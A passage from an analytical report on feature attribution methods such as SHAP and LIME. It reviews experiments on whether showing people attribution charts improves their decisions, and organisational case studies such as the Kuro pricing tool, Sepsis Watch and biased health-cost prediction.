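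People also use language models to classify rows of a table, such as loan applications written out as text. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) studies SHAP for this use in finance and notes that it takes a lot of compute because each explanation requires many runs of the model. The paper also prompts the model to label each feature's expected impact as positive, neutral or negative, which takes much less compute than SHAP. Agreement between the labels and the SHAP scores doesn't prove either right, since the label a model gives a feature need not match how it uses that feature in a prediction.

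In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP and other attribution methods on features that a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, had extracted from a language model's internal activity. The methods agreed fairly well with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but poorly with how the language model's output changed when the researchers switched the features off or strengthened them. Most of the associations with these measured effects disappeared after a correction for the number of comparisons. The attributions came from small classifiers trained on the features, while the measured effects came from the language model itself, so some of the mismatch may reflect differences between the classifiers and the language model rather than errors in the attribution methods.

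## Experiments with people who are shown the scores

An inaccurate attribution can still help someone, for example by drawing attention to a typing error, and an exact one can mislead. Researchers test what happens in practice by giving people a task, showing some of them the scores and comparing the results.

Whether showing people the scores helps them depends on what the experiment measures. Suppose a bank shows its loan officers a model's recommendations together with bar charts of the attribution scores. It could record how often the officers' final decisions are right, how often they accept the model's mistakes, how well they can predict its next output, or how much they say they trust it. One of these can improve while another gets worse. Say the model is right on 84 of every 100 applications. Without charts, the officers accept 94 per cent of its correct recommendations and 40 per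 cent of its wrong ones. With charts, they accept 96 per cent and 50 per cent. Their decisions are right 88.6 per cent of the time in both cases, but with charts they accept a quarter more of the model's mistakes.

### Judging a classifier by its explanations

The first experiments with LIME had favourable results. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three for their 2016 paper. Two used the newsgroup classifier that relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting". The researchers trained a second version after removing many of these words from the data by hand. The original classified more held-out newsgroup posts correctly (94.0 per cent against 88.6) but fewer web pages about Christianity and atheism (57.3 per cent against 69.0).

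Workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, saw both classifiers' explanations for up to six posts, with up to six words per explanation. They then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues tried two explanation methods and two ways of selecting posts, with 100 people for each combination. People were good at picking the better classifier in all four combinations, even though the other one was more accurate on the newsgroup posts. They did best with LIME and a varied selection of posts.

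In the second experiment, workers repaired the poor classifier. Ten people each saw explanations of ten posts and marked words that the classifier should not use. For each person, the researchers retrained the classifier without the words that person had marked. They gave each of the ten new classifiers to five more people, then gave each of the resulting 50 to another five, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers knew nothing about machine learning and did not know that the web pages existed. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average.

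For the third experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw which patches LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned the background.

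The newsgroup experiments had no group that saw predictions without explanations. The students who judged the wolf classifier answered the same questions twice, so some may have noticed the snow only because they looked again. They also never saw explanations of a sound wolf classifier, and their loss of trust is useful only if they would have kept trusting one. Adebayo and colleagues later found that several attribution methods highlight a hospital tag whether or not the network relies on it, so explanations could also make a sound classifier look flawed.

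Checking was also unusually easy in these tasks. Anyone can see that the word "Posting" has nothing to do with religion, without reading the rest of the post or knowing which group it came from. And the participants judged a classifier as a whole, whereas a loan officer has to decide individual cases.

### Predicting a model and following it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. For some people the model used two features, bathrooms and floor area, and for others it used eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed. Because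 the weights were the model itself rather than an approximation of it, the experiments test how people use an exact explanation.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly better at guessing what it would predict. But their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people who had the eight-feature black box. Following the model would have helped on typical apartments, where it was more accurate than the participants' final estimates. People who saw the two weights also reported more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

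Seeing the weights made people worse at correcting one kind of model error. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000. People who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the weight that caused the error was on their screen.

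Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the weights distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out unusual apartments almost removed the difference. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than people had in the first two experiments. Other details of the procedure had also changed, so the early estimates may not explain the improvement. A bank could still easily try this by having officers record a view of each application before they open the chart.

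### Accuracy with and without explanations

Many early studies found that people became more accurate when a model explained its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these studies the model would have done better still without the person. These are some of the results they collected:

| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model and explanation |
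|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% right | 87.0% right | 74.6% right |
| Guessing someone's income bracket | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Judging nutrition | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Estimating apartment prices | Off by $331,000 | Off by $200,000 | Off by $232,000 |

When a model is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that persuades them to copy it will raise their accuracy. An explanation could therefore raise accuracy without helping anyone tell the model's correct predictions from its incorrect ones.

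Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The model was right about 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. One group worked alone and another saw the model's recommendation and its confidence. Further groups, of about 100 people each, also saw explanations. These were words highlighted by LIME or phrases picked by one of the researchers for the reviews, and short written arguments for the LSAT.

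People with the model did better than either the model or people alone, but none of the explanations significantly improved their accuracy further on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time. They reached 89 per cent when they saw the model's recommendation and its confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw LIME's highlights. Phrases picked by a researcher did no better than LIME's, which suggests that more faithful attributions would not have improved accuracy either.

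Participants' opinions of the AI were a poor guide to their accuracy. One group answering LSAT questions saw an argument for the model's answer and, when the model's confidence was low, an argument for its second-ranked answer too. In this group, 63 per cent found the AI useful, compared with 45 per cent of those who saw only the model's confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

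The best current summary is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), which combines 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study measured how often people made the right choice. Haag reports the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much accuracy varies from person to person. A model with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations over no help, and by 0.09 over a model without explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16).

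An effect of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54 per cent of people without them. In the beer task, where the standard deviation was five or six percentage points, that would be about half a percentage point. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, but this did not differ significantly from the effects of counterfactuals (−0.02) or similar examples (0.07).

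Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Studies with a high risk of bias, for instance because they dropped participants after assigning them to groups, had an average effect of 0.28. Those with a low risk averaged 0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero. Haag also had to use a single baseline for models that display their confidence and models that don't. A lender whose software already shows the model's confidence might gain less from adding a chart. In two controlled studies on loan approval and job screening, Cau and Spano compared explanations of single cases with explanations of the whole model, and found that the model's confidence was the strongest predictor in both tasks.

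### Accepting the model's mistakes

An average effect near zero can hide a benefit and a harm of similar size. Bansal and colleagues found, using beer reviews and LSAT questions, that explaining the model's choice made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A highlighted sentence of praise supports the label "positive" even if the review turns negative at the end, and a reader who stops at the highlight will miss that change.

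Book reviews were an exception, with highlights improving people's accuracy by 5 per cent on the reviews the model got wrong. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues think this may have taught them to rely on the model less. The researchers also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers when the model was unsure. As they had hoped, people agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

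The best test of whether explanations protect professionals from a bad model is a randomised trial by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. An AI model gave its own ratings. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heat maps on the X-rays.

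Healthcare Dive reported that, with a standard model, the clinicians' accuracy rose 2.9 percentage points above their baseline, and 4.4 points when they also saw heat maps. With a model that the researchers had made systematically biased, accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Adding heat maps reduced that loss by 2.3 points, only about a fifth, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The trial is strong evidence against using heat maps as a safeguard, since the participants were trained for the task and had the X-rays in front of them. Another kind of explanation, or training in how such models fail, might still have worked better.

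### How readers fill in the meaning

Data scientists also misread these charts. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 of them a table of census data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and software for explaining the model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a tool for generalised additive models, which add up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had hidden problems in the material and asked questions that should have exposed them.

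| Hidden problem | Example | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Invented values | The average age, 38, replaced the real age of some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One category under several names | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker", "Federal Govt" | 1 of 11 |
| The same information twice | Education as a label and as a number | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours in four uneven groups | 3 of 11 |
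| Old data | A model trained on 1994 data, applied to the present | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to learn from | Suggest improvements after seeing 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Every participant used a tool, so these counts cannot show whether the tools helped. They do show that a problem can affect a chart without the reader noticing. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the charts showed, although they had tutorials. Many leaned towards deploying the model after noticing something suspicious. This happened even when Kaur and colleagues replaced the explanations with nonsensical ones, though less often among experienced people.

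Some readers misread attributions because they don't understand the method, such as what a bar is relative to, but even a reader who knows the method perfectly can go wrong. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that an attribution shows which part of the input mattered but not how the model interpreted it. In their example, a classifier labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive, and "Mexican" is highlighted. The highlight doesn't show whether the model responds to the country or to the type of food. A reader who assumes it is the country might expect replacing "Mexican" with "Indian" to change the result, while one who assumes it is the type of food might expect "fish" to change it.

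Jacovi and colleagues draw on psychological research to explain how people fill this gap. People tend to understand a machine by imagining what they would have been thinking in its place, as they do even with simple moving shapes. In the loan example, the chart adds a point for three credit applications in a year. A loan officer may read this as "the applicant seems desperate for money", because that is why the applications would worry a loan officer. The model has only a weight, so it would add the same point for a careful borrower comparing offers.

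Something similar may have happened in the wolf experiment. The classifier labelled a photograph "wolf" whenever it had snow or a light area at the bottom, and a highlighted white patch is consistent with both. A student who concluded that the classifier was detecting snow might have expected it to recognise a husky on pale sand. Ribeiro and colleagues counted "snow" and "background" as equally correct, so their result doesn't show which of the two the students thought the classifier was using.

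Jacovi and colleagues present an argument without an experiment, but experimenters could test it by asking people to predict the model's output on altered inputs. Jacovi and colleagues count an explanation as successful if such tests do not contradict the reader's idea of the model. They recommend stating what the feature is being contrasted with and letting readers change the input themselves. The second recommendation is close to the repeated querying that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend on mathematical grounds.

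A reader who supplies the missing meaning is also likely to find the result convincing. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* of an "illusion of understanding", in which people wrongly believe they understand a model. They describe a doctor who follows flawed advice because the explanation agrees with the doctor's existing view. This may partly explain why Bansal's participants accepted more wrong answers when they saw highlights, since the highlighted words were usually sensible reasons for the answer.

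### When explanations help

Some studies find that explanations improve decisions. *Explainable AI improves task performance* (2024) reports on two preregistered experiments in which specialists worked either with a black-box model or with one that added heat maps. The heat maps were meant to let them check the model's predictions against their own knowledge and overrule the wrong ones. Specialists performed better with the heat maps.

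As in the newsgroup and wolf experiments, readers here could compare the highlighted part directly with what they knew. Checking a beer review takes more work, because a person has to read the rest of the review to find out whether the highlighted sentence is decisive, and that is the whole task. A loan officer can't check a prediction at all until the borrower repays or defaults. Attributions probably help most when people can reject a bad reason at a glance. But I infer this from studies that differ in many other ways, and the JAMA trial is evidence against a simple version of it, because the biased model misled clinicians even though they could see the highlighted parts of the X-rays.

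Feedback on whether people's answers were right may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people working with AI. In a typical study, people had one session of 30 cases, with no practice, and were never told which answers were correct. Only ten studies gave such feedback to any group.

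Berger and colleagues compared each team of a person and an AI with whichever of the two did better alone. Teams that had explanations but no feedback scored 0.31 standard deviations below that level. Teams with both scored 0.30 above it, although the uncertainty range included zero. Among teams without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help once people can learn from experience when to believe them.

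This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence for it is indirect. None of the 74 studies varied only the feedback, and the favourable estimate is based on 24 comparisons. Bansal's experiment also shows how such a pattern could arise without any help from explanations. Participants received feedback after every review. Those who saw explanations did better than either the model or people alone, but so did those who saw only the model's confidence. In any case, a loan officer would have to wait months or years for feedback, and would never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

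### Short tasks and hired participants

Most of these experiments lasted minutes. The people who judged reviews for Bansal and colleagues spent 13 minutes on average and earned $3.35. In the first apartment experiment, participants practised on ten apartments, estimated twelve more and received $2.50. A single session can't show whether someone who uses the same model every day for a year would learn its weaknesses or stop looking at the charts.

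The participants also saw far more mistakes than many real users would. Bansal's model misclassified 16 per cent of the reviews. If a model makes one mistake in 100 cases, about three-quarters of 30-case sessions would contain no mistakes. People who rarely see mistakes may be less alert to them, so over-reliance could be worse at work than in the experiments.

Most participants also decided alone, and their decisions had no consequences for anyone else. The clinicians in the JAMA trial were answering a survey about nine written cases and could not examine the patients or order more tests. A loan officer may have a target for the number of applications to process, and a manager who asks for reasons whenever someone overrides the model. Either could affect the officer's decisions more than the design of the chart does. Researchers leave these pressures out on purpose to make the effect of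 the explanation easier to isolate.

The participants in all the experiments described here acted as decision-makers or developers, and none had just been refused. The results therefore don't show whether a chart would help the applicant whose income a clerk mistyped to spot the error or to get the lender to correct it.

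## Studies of organisations that use classifiers

Somebody in a firm first has to decide who sees an attribution chart, how much time they get to read it and what happens if they disagree with the model, whereas each participant in an experiment just gets a case and a chart. Researchers have studied firms' decisions mostly through interviews, and occasionally by working inside a company or analysing its records.

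### Who sees the charts

Most of the people who look at attributions at work build the models themselves. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. Some twenty were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Feature attribution was by far the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Engineers used the scores to check and debug models before release. Subject-matter experts, such as loan officers and content moderators, were the next largest group of readers.

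The paper describes eight uses in detail, five of them for engineers. In the other three, the attributions went to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and the organisations judged the explanations by completeness, which wrong scores can also satisfy. None of the explanations in the eight uses went to the people the decisions were about.

Bhatt and colleagues found several reasons for this. Organisations judged explanations against the views of their own experts, and attributions often differed from those views. Some organisations therefore had experts vet the explanations before users saw them. Some kinds of explanation also took too long to compute while a user waited, and some could leak information about the model or its data.

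Experts' intuition is a reasonable guide to whether a model is sensible, but a poor test of whether an attribution is accurate. If a lender's model had learned to rely on the day of the week, an accurate attribution chart would look wrong to any loan officer. A firm that released only the charts its experts liked would hide the ones that revealed a problem. The engineers in the study took a better approach and treated such mismatches as a reason to investigate the model.

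Most of the organisations that already used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body that promotes responsible AI, and about half were academic or non-profit. They were probably more interested in transparency than a typical firm, yet few showed explanations to outsiders. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (2020) reached the same conclusion, but it came from a workshop held with the Partnership on AI, so it is not independent confirmation. The interviews are also old. Explanation methods have since become routine in finance, according to the Bank of England's 2024 survey, but a firm can use a method without showing the results to its customers.

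### When two charts disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies who regularly used attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 said they almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree.

Nearly all of them (24) knew that the sizes of scores can't be compared between methods. But 19 thought the signs should match, and 18 paid close attention to the order of the top features. One described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. They concluded that the prediction could be trusted with the first explanation but not with the second. That conclusion can't be right, because both explanations describe the same prediction. The signs can also differ when both methods are correct,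 as they do for the income bar and the income slope in the loan example.

In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people (13 from universities and 12 from industry) pairs of charts for the same criminal defendant and asked which they would rely on. A third of the participants' reasons concerned a method's theory or how recently it was published, another third concerned how well a chart matched their intuition, and 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Participants had no access to the model, so they could not check the charts against it.

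When asked about their own jobs, 14 participants said they had met such disagreements. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as choosing the method with the best documentation, and five had no way to resolve the conflict. Only two mentioned measuring fidelity. The paper's summary reports that 86 per cent of responses described arbitrary rules or no solution, which is 12 people out of 14. Even if the 14 were a random sample of data scientists, the true share could be anywhere between 57 and 98 per cent.

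### Knowing what colleagues did

Staff often want to know what their colleagues did with similar advice, which no attribution includes. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) gives an imagined example of an engineer who has to choose the size of a company's rented servers. If the servers are too small, the company's systems may crash, and servers that are too large waste money. A program recommends a size and justifies it with data on past use. The engineer answers to several other teams and may not dare to accept the recommendation without knowing what they think of it. Ehsan and Riedl suggest an experiment in which one group sees only the technical explanation and another also sees colleagues' votes, but they report no results.

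*Expanding Explainability*, by Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, developed the idea with a second scenario, based loosely on incidents their interviewees described. A seller of cloud software checks a program's recommended price and its technical explanations, finds them sound, makes the bid and loses the client. The explanations could all be accurate and still omit, for instance, that a pandemic had cut the client's budget.

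Twenty-nine people saw a mock-up of a tool that recommends prices. Eight were sellers, and most of the rest worked in cybersecurity or health care. They first saw a recommended price of $100 and the features behind it, and named their own price. They then saw what three colleagues had done with the tool's earlier advice, when and why. After that, 26 of the 29 lowered their price, and the average fell from $110.70 to $73.80. Average confidence rose from 6.4 to 8.3 out of 10.

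These figures are little evidence of whether such information improves decisions. The researchers wrote the colleagues' comments, and one described a director who sold below cost to keep a customer, so the fall in prices is not surprising. There was no correct price to compare with, and the added confidence may have been misplaced. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design the study to measure effects. But *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) describes the study as finding that this kind of information helped people adjust their trust to the AI's performance, which a mock-up cannot show.

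The interviews are more informative than the prices. A security analyst said that knowing a colleague had made a similar choice "distributes the risk". This is a concern about blame, and a more accurate feature attribution would not ease it. The same analyst thought a record of who did what would be valuable in an audit, but warned that some employers would use it for surveillance. People who see their colleagues' decisions may also copy a senior person's mistake.

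In *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI*, Ehsan, Saha and colleagues (2023) describe a pricing tool at a large technology company, which they call Kuro. The company had spent $5 million on it, and a typical sale was worth between $500,000 and $2 million. Kuro had a reported accuracy of 90 per cent and displayed its confidence and top three features beside every price. Yet only 10 per cent of the sellers used it, and only 2 per cent of those, or one seller in 500 overall, found it useful.

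The sellers gave several reasons for not using Kuro. Less experienced sellers saw it as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it. Experienced sellers thought they knew better than the tool. Anyone who overrode a price faced audits and had to involve superiors, so it was easier not to consult the tool. Some suspected that the technical staff wanted to automate sellers' jobs. The tool was designed for one person setting a price alone, but about five people served each client and discussed prices with one another.

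As a trial, the researchers asked sellers to record borderline recommendations in a shared spreadsheet and to note whether they had accepted the price, with a one-line reason. The spreadsheet had more than 400 entries within a week, and the share of sellers using Kuro rose to 42 per cent. The company then built the same information into the tool, and the share rose to 87 per cent.

This is good evidence that a list of top features was not enough to make the tool useful to its intended users, but weaker evidence that colleagues' comments caused the increase. There was no comparison group, the company was focusing heavily on the problem that year, and it had recruited one of the researchers to solve it. The paper reports how many sellers used Kuro but not whether their prices improved. If the experienced sellers did know better, greater use could have made the company's results worse.

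### Time and roles

Someone needs the time to read an explanation and the authority to act on it. If a loan officer handles 40 applications a day and spends three minutes on the chart for each, reading charts takes two hours a day. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that managers must set aside time for explanations during ordinary work and should treat explaining an AI's output as a job for a team.

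Herrmann studied two manufacturers that wanted to predict machinery faults from sensor readings. At one of them, a pump maker, a model flagged unusual readings from customers' sites. Data analysts worked out which combination of readings had triggered each alert, and service technicians judged whether it meant a fault or a rare but harmless event. When they understood an alert, they added a rule to a simpler program, which could then display the reasons if the same situation recurred. The staff were in effect building a surrogate one case at a time, and it had the usual limit of a surrogate, because its rules covered only situations they had already met and understood.

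At a car manufacturer, early tests produced many false warnings, and a plant operator had to walk to the machine to check each one. Managers considered allowing only a few "key users" to adjust the system, partly because they feared operators would change the warning thresholds to avoid work. The operators objected that key users would know too little about the individual machines. A better explanation of the warnings would not have settled this dispute, because it was about who could be trusted to act on them. Herrmann's evidence for the car manufacturer comes from company documents and four interviews, and the chapter describes options people discussed rather than measured results. Neither company was using feature attribution itself.

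Staff sometimes have to work out the explanation for a classifier's output themselves. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) is a study of Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning model used at Duke University Hospital to estimate which emergency patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Specialist nurses monitored the estimates and phoned the doctors in charge. The estimates came without explanations, so nurses looked through a patient's record before calling. They also had to judge when and how to interrupt a busy doctor to discuss an estimate. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because it mends the disruption that a new tool causes, and they note that organisations rarely recognise it.

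The nurses gave reasons to suspect sepsis but did not explain the model, which may have relied on something else in the record. Reasons to suspect sepsis may be all a doctor needs when deciding whether to examine a patient, but someone deciding whether the hospital should keep using the model needs an explanation of the model itself. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) similarly concludes that clinical software with explanations does not always meet clinicians' needs better than software without them.

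### What interviews can establish

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. In the study of Kuro, sellers ignored an accurate tool because disagreeing with it led to an audit. A designer might not have guessed this beforehand, and an experiment with hired participants would not have revealed it, because nobody audits the participants.

Interviews are much less useful for finding out how common a problem is or what effect a change has. Researchers usually talk to people they can reach, often in a single organisation. For example, Slavova and Zhauniarovich interviewed 15 people about security tools at one financial company for *We Really Need the Help of AI*. People may also be wrong about what helps them. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, participants who most often called the AI useful were no more accurate than the others.

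Firms could collect better evidence cheaply. A company like Kuro's owner could add colleagues' comments for half of its sales teams, chosen at random, and wait six months before adding them for the rest. It could then compare the two groups' prices and lost sales, as well as their use of the tool. This would measure the effect of the comments in a real workplace, although interviews would still be the best way to find out why it occurred.

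### Predicting cost instead of need

An attribution can be exact and the model's predictions accurate even when the model is predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that chose patients for a programme of extra care at an American hospital. The programme was meant for people with the greatest medical needs, but the software ranked patients by how much their care would cost.

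Race was not an input, and the software predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this gap would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

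A small invented model shows why an attribution would miss the problem. Suppose that

predicted cost = $1,000 + 0.6 × last year's cost + $500 × number of chronic conditions

and that the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. Patients A and B are equally ill, but B lives far from the clinic and missed several appointments.

| | Average patient | Patient A | Patient B |
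|---|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Last year's cost | $5,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |
| Attribution for conditions | | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Attribution for last year's cost | | +$3,000 | +$600 |
| Predicted cost | $5,000 | $9,000 | $6,600 |

The programme accepts A and rejects B. The attributions are exact because the model is a weighted sum, and they show that the difference comes entirely from last year's cost. The prediction may also be right, since B will probably miss appointments again next year. The mistake was to treat cost as a measure of need. The chart has no bar for that choice because the coming year's cost is the model's output, not one of its inputs.

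Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, discuss a related example in which past cost is only an input. A model uses it to predict which patients will return to hospital, and underestimates the risk for a racial group that could not afford enough care. An attribution would show that low past costs reduced the estimate, but not that the costs were low because people had gone without treatment. This error is easier to detect, because the hospital can compare the predictions with the number of patients in each group who return. In the case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have revealed the fault. They found it by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. When they worked with the software's maker to predict a combination of cost and health instead, the bias fell by 84 per cent.

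### The Apple Card

The Apple Card dispute began in November 2019, when the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that his credit limit on the card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others described similar experiences. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, did not use gender as an input.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated and published its report in March 2021. It analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination against women. The bank could name the factors, such as credit scores, debts and missed payments, behind the decisions that people had complained about. Many complainants had assumed that spouses who share finances would get the same terms, but a lender may distinguish between someone who holds an account and someone who only has permission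 to use a partner's card. The regulator did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

A chart of each spouse's attributions could have helped with the first complaint. If it had shown that a short credit history accounted for most of the difference, the couple would at least have known what to question. But the chart could not have shown whether the card treated women worse in general.

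The finding is also limited, because the regulator tested only whether the bank had broken lending law, not whether credit records are a fair basis for lending. For example, if a couple has always put its loans in the husband's name, the wife's own credit record will be short, and a lender that treats all short records alike will give her less credit.

In both disputes, investigators compared outcomes between groups. They found a serious fault in the health-care software and cleared the Apple Card of unlawful discrimination. Attribution charts would probably have looked equally reasonable in both cases, with bars for medical history in one and credit history in the other.

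### What has no bar in the chart

Several decisions that affect a loan applicant are made before the classifier runs or after it returns a score. The table lists six of them for the lender described at the start of the report, with a way to check each.

| Decision | How it could go wrong | A way to check |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The model predicts any default, when the lender cares about how much money it loses | Compare the scores with actual losses |
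| Who is in the data | The lender knows only whether the people it approved repaid | Approve a few random applicants below the usual standard |
| Measurement | The form has no place for income from a second job | Compare a sample of files with bank statements |
| Threshold | The lender sets the cut-off at 20 per cent without considering other values | Count approvals and defaults under other cut-offs |
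| Staff discretion | Officers override the model for some kinds of applicant but not for others | Compare the model's advice with the final decisions |
| Appeals | Nobody tells applicants how to correct an error | Count the appeals and how many succeed |

The data problem can be especially hard to notice. Suppose loan officers used to approve people with a missed payment only if they had large savings, which the files did not record. These borrowers rarely defaulted, so a model trained on them would learn that missed payments are harmless. The chart's bar for a missed payment would correctly be close to zero, and the lender would start approving people who had missed payments and no savings.

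The boundary between what an attribution can and can't show is sometimes unclear. If a method explains the refusal instead of the estimated risk, its calculation includes the cut-off. The scores would then show how each feature helped to push the applicant's estimated risk past 20 per cent, but not why the lender chose that cut-off. An attribution can also hint at a data problem, as when LIME highlighted the snow behind the wolves.

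### How much of the system to explain

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst et al., 2019) argues that computer scientists who study fairness draw the boundary of a system too narrowly. A researcher may prove that a court's risk scores satisfy a definition of fairness, but what happens to defendants also depends on whether judges follow the scores, and for which defendants. The paper uses the term "framing trap" for the failure to model the whole system that the outcome depends on.

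They describe four other traps, which Ehsan and colleagues connect to explanation. The "portability" trap is assuming that a tool built for one setting will work in another. The "formalism" trap is replacing a disputed idea such as fairness with a formula, and the "solutionism" trap is assuming that the answer must be technical. The "ripple effect" trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Kuro is an example of this last trap, because the audits that came with the tool taught sellers to avoid it.

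The argument applies to explanation because people usually want to know why an outcome happened, and a classifier may produce only part of it. Ehsan and Riedl argue that explanations should cover the people and the AI together. They give the example of a facial recognition system that misclassified women of colour more often than other people. The make-up of its training data can explain this, but a map of the important pixels in one photograph cannot.

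Smart and Kasirzadeh argue more generally, using an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher announces that a class of 50 will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A. The explanation that she wrote an original and thoughtful final is true but incomplete, because several students may have done that. Mary got the A because her final was the best and the teacher had decided to award only one.

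A lender can create the same situation. Suppose it has enough money to approve 700 of every 1,000 applicants, and chooses those with the lowest estimated risk. One month the cut-off is 20 per cent, so someone with an estimate of 19 per cent gets a loan. The next month more low-risk people apply and the cut-off falls to 18 per cent, so an applicant with the same features is refused. The two applicants' charts are identical, and the different results come from the lender's budget and the other applicants.

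Smart and Kasirzadeh use the term "socio-structural explanation" for an account that explains a model's output partly by the institutions, rules and distribution of resources around the model. They think in some uses, such as health care, the most important constraints on a model's behaviour may lie outside the model.

Deciding where such an explanation should stop is hard. A full account of one loan refusal could include interest rates, local wages and the history of housing policy. Smart and Kasirzadeh accept that the right explanation depends on the question, and that a map of important pixels may be enough for a program that tells cats from dogs. This suggests including a part of the surroundings only if changing it could change the answer. For an applicant who wants to know why an identical applicant got a loan last month, the explanation would include the lender's budget and the other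 applications, but not the history of housing policy.

### In defence of a narrow tool

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that designers built these methods to explain a model's predictions, not institutions. Lundberg and Lee, for example, set out to explain a model's prediction. An engineer who wants to know whether a model relies on a hospital tag doesn't need a history of the hospital. On this view, Selbst and colleagues have identified a mistake in how people use the tools, not in the tools themselves. This is a sound defence of the methods as a way to explain predictions, but it also means that a firm can't use an attribution to show that its decisions are fair.

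Attributions can also lead people to ask wider questions. If a bar chart for a health programme showed that past spending mattered more than illness, a doctor might well ask why. Smart and Kasirzadeh's example begins with an attribution that highlights cost. But the reader has to know enough to find that suspicious. To someone who assumes that sick people cost more, a large bar for past spending looks like evidence that the model works.

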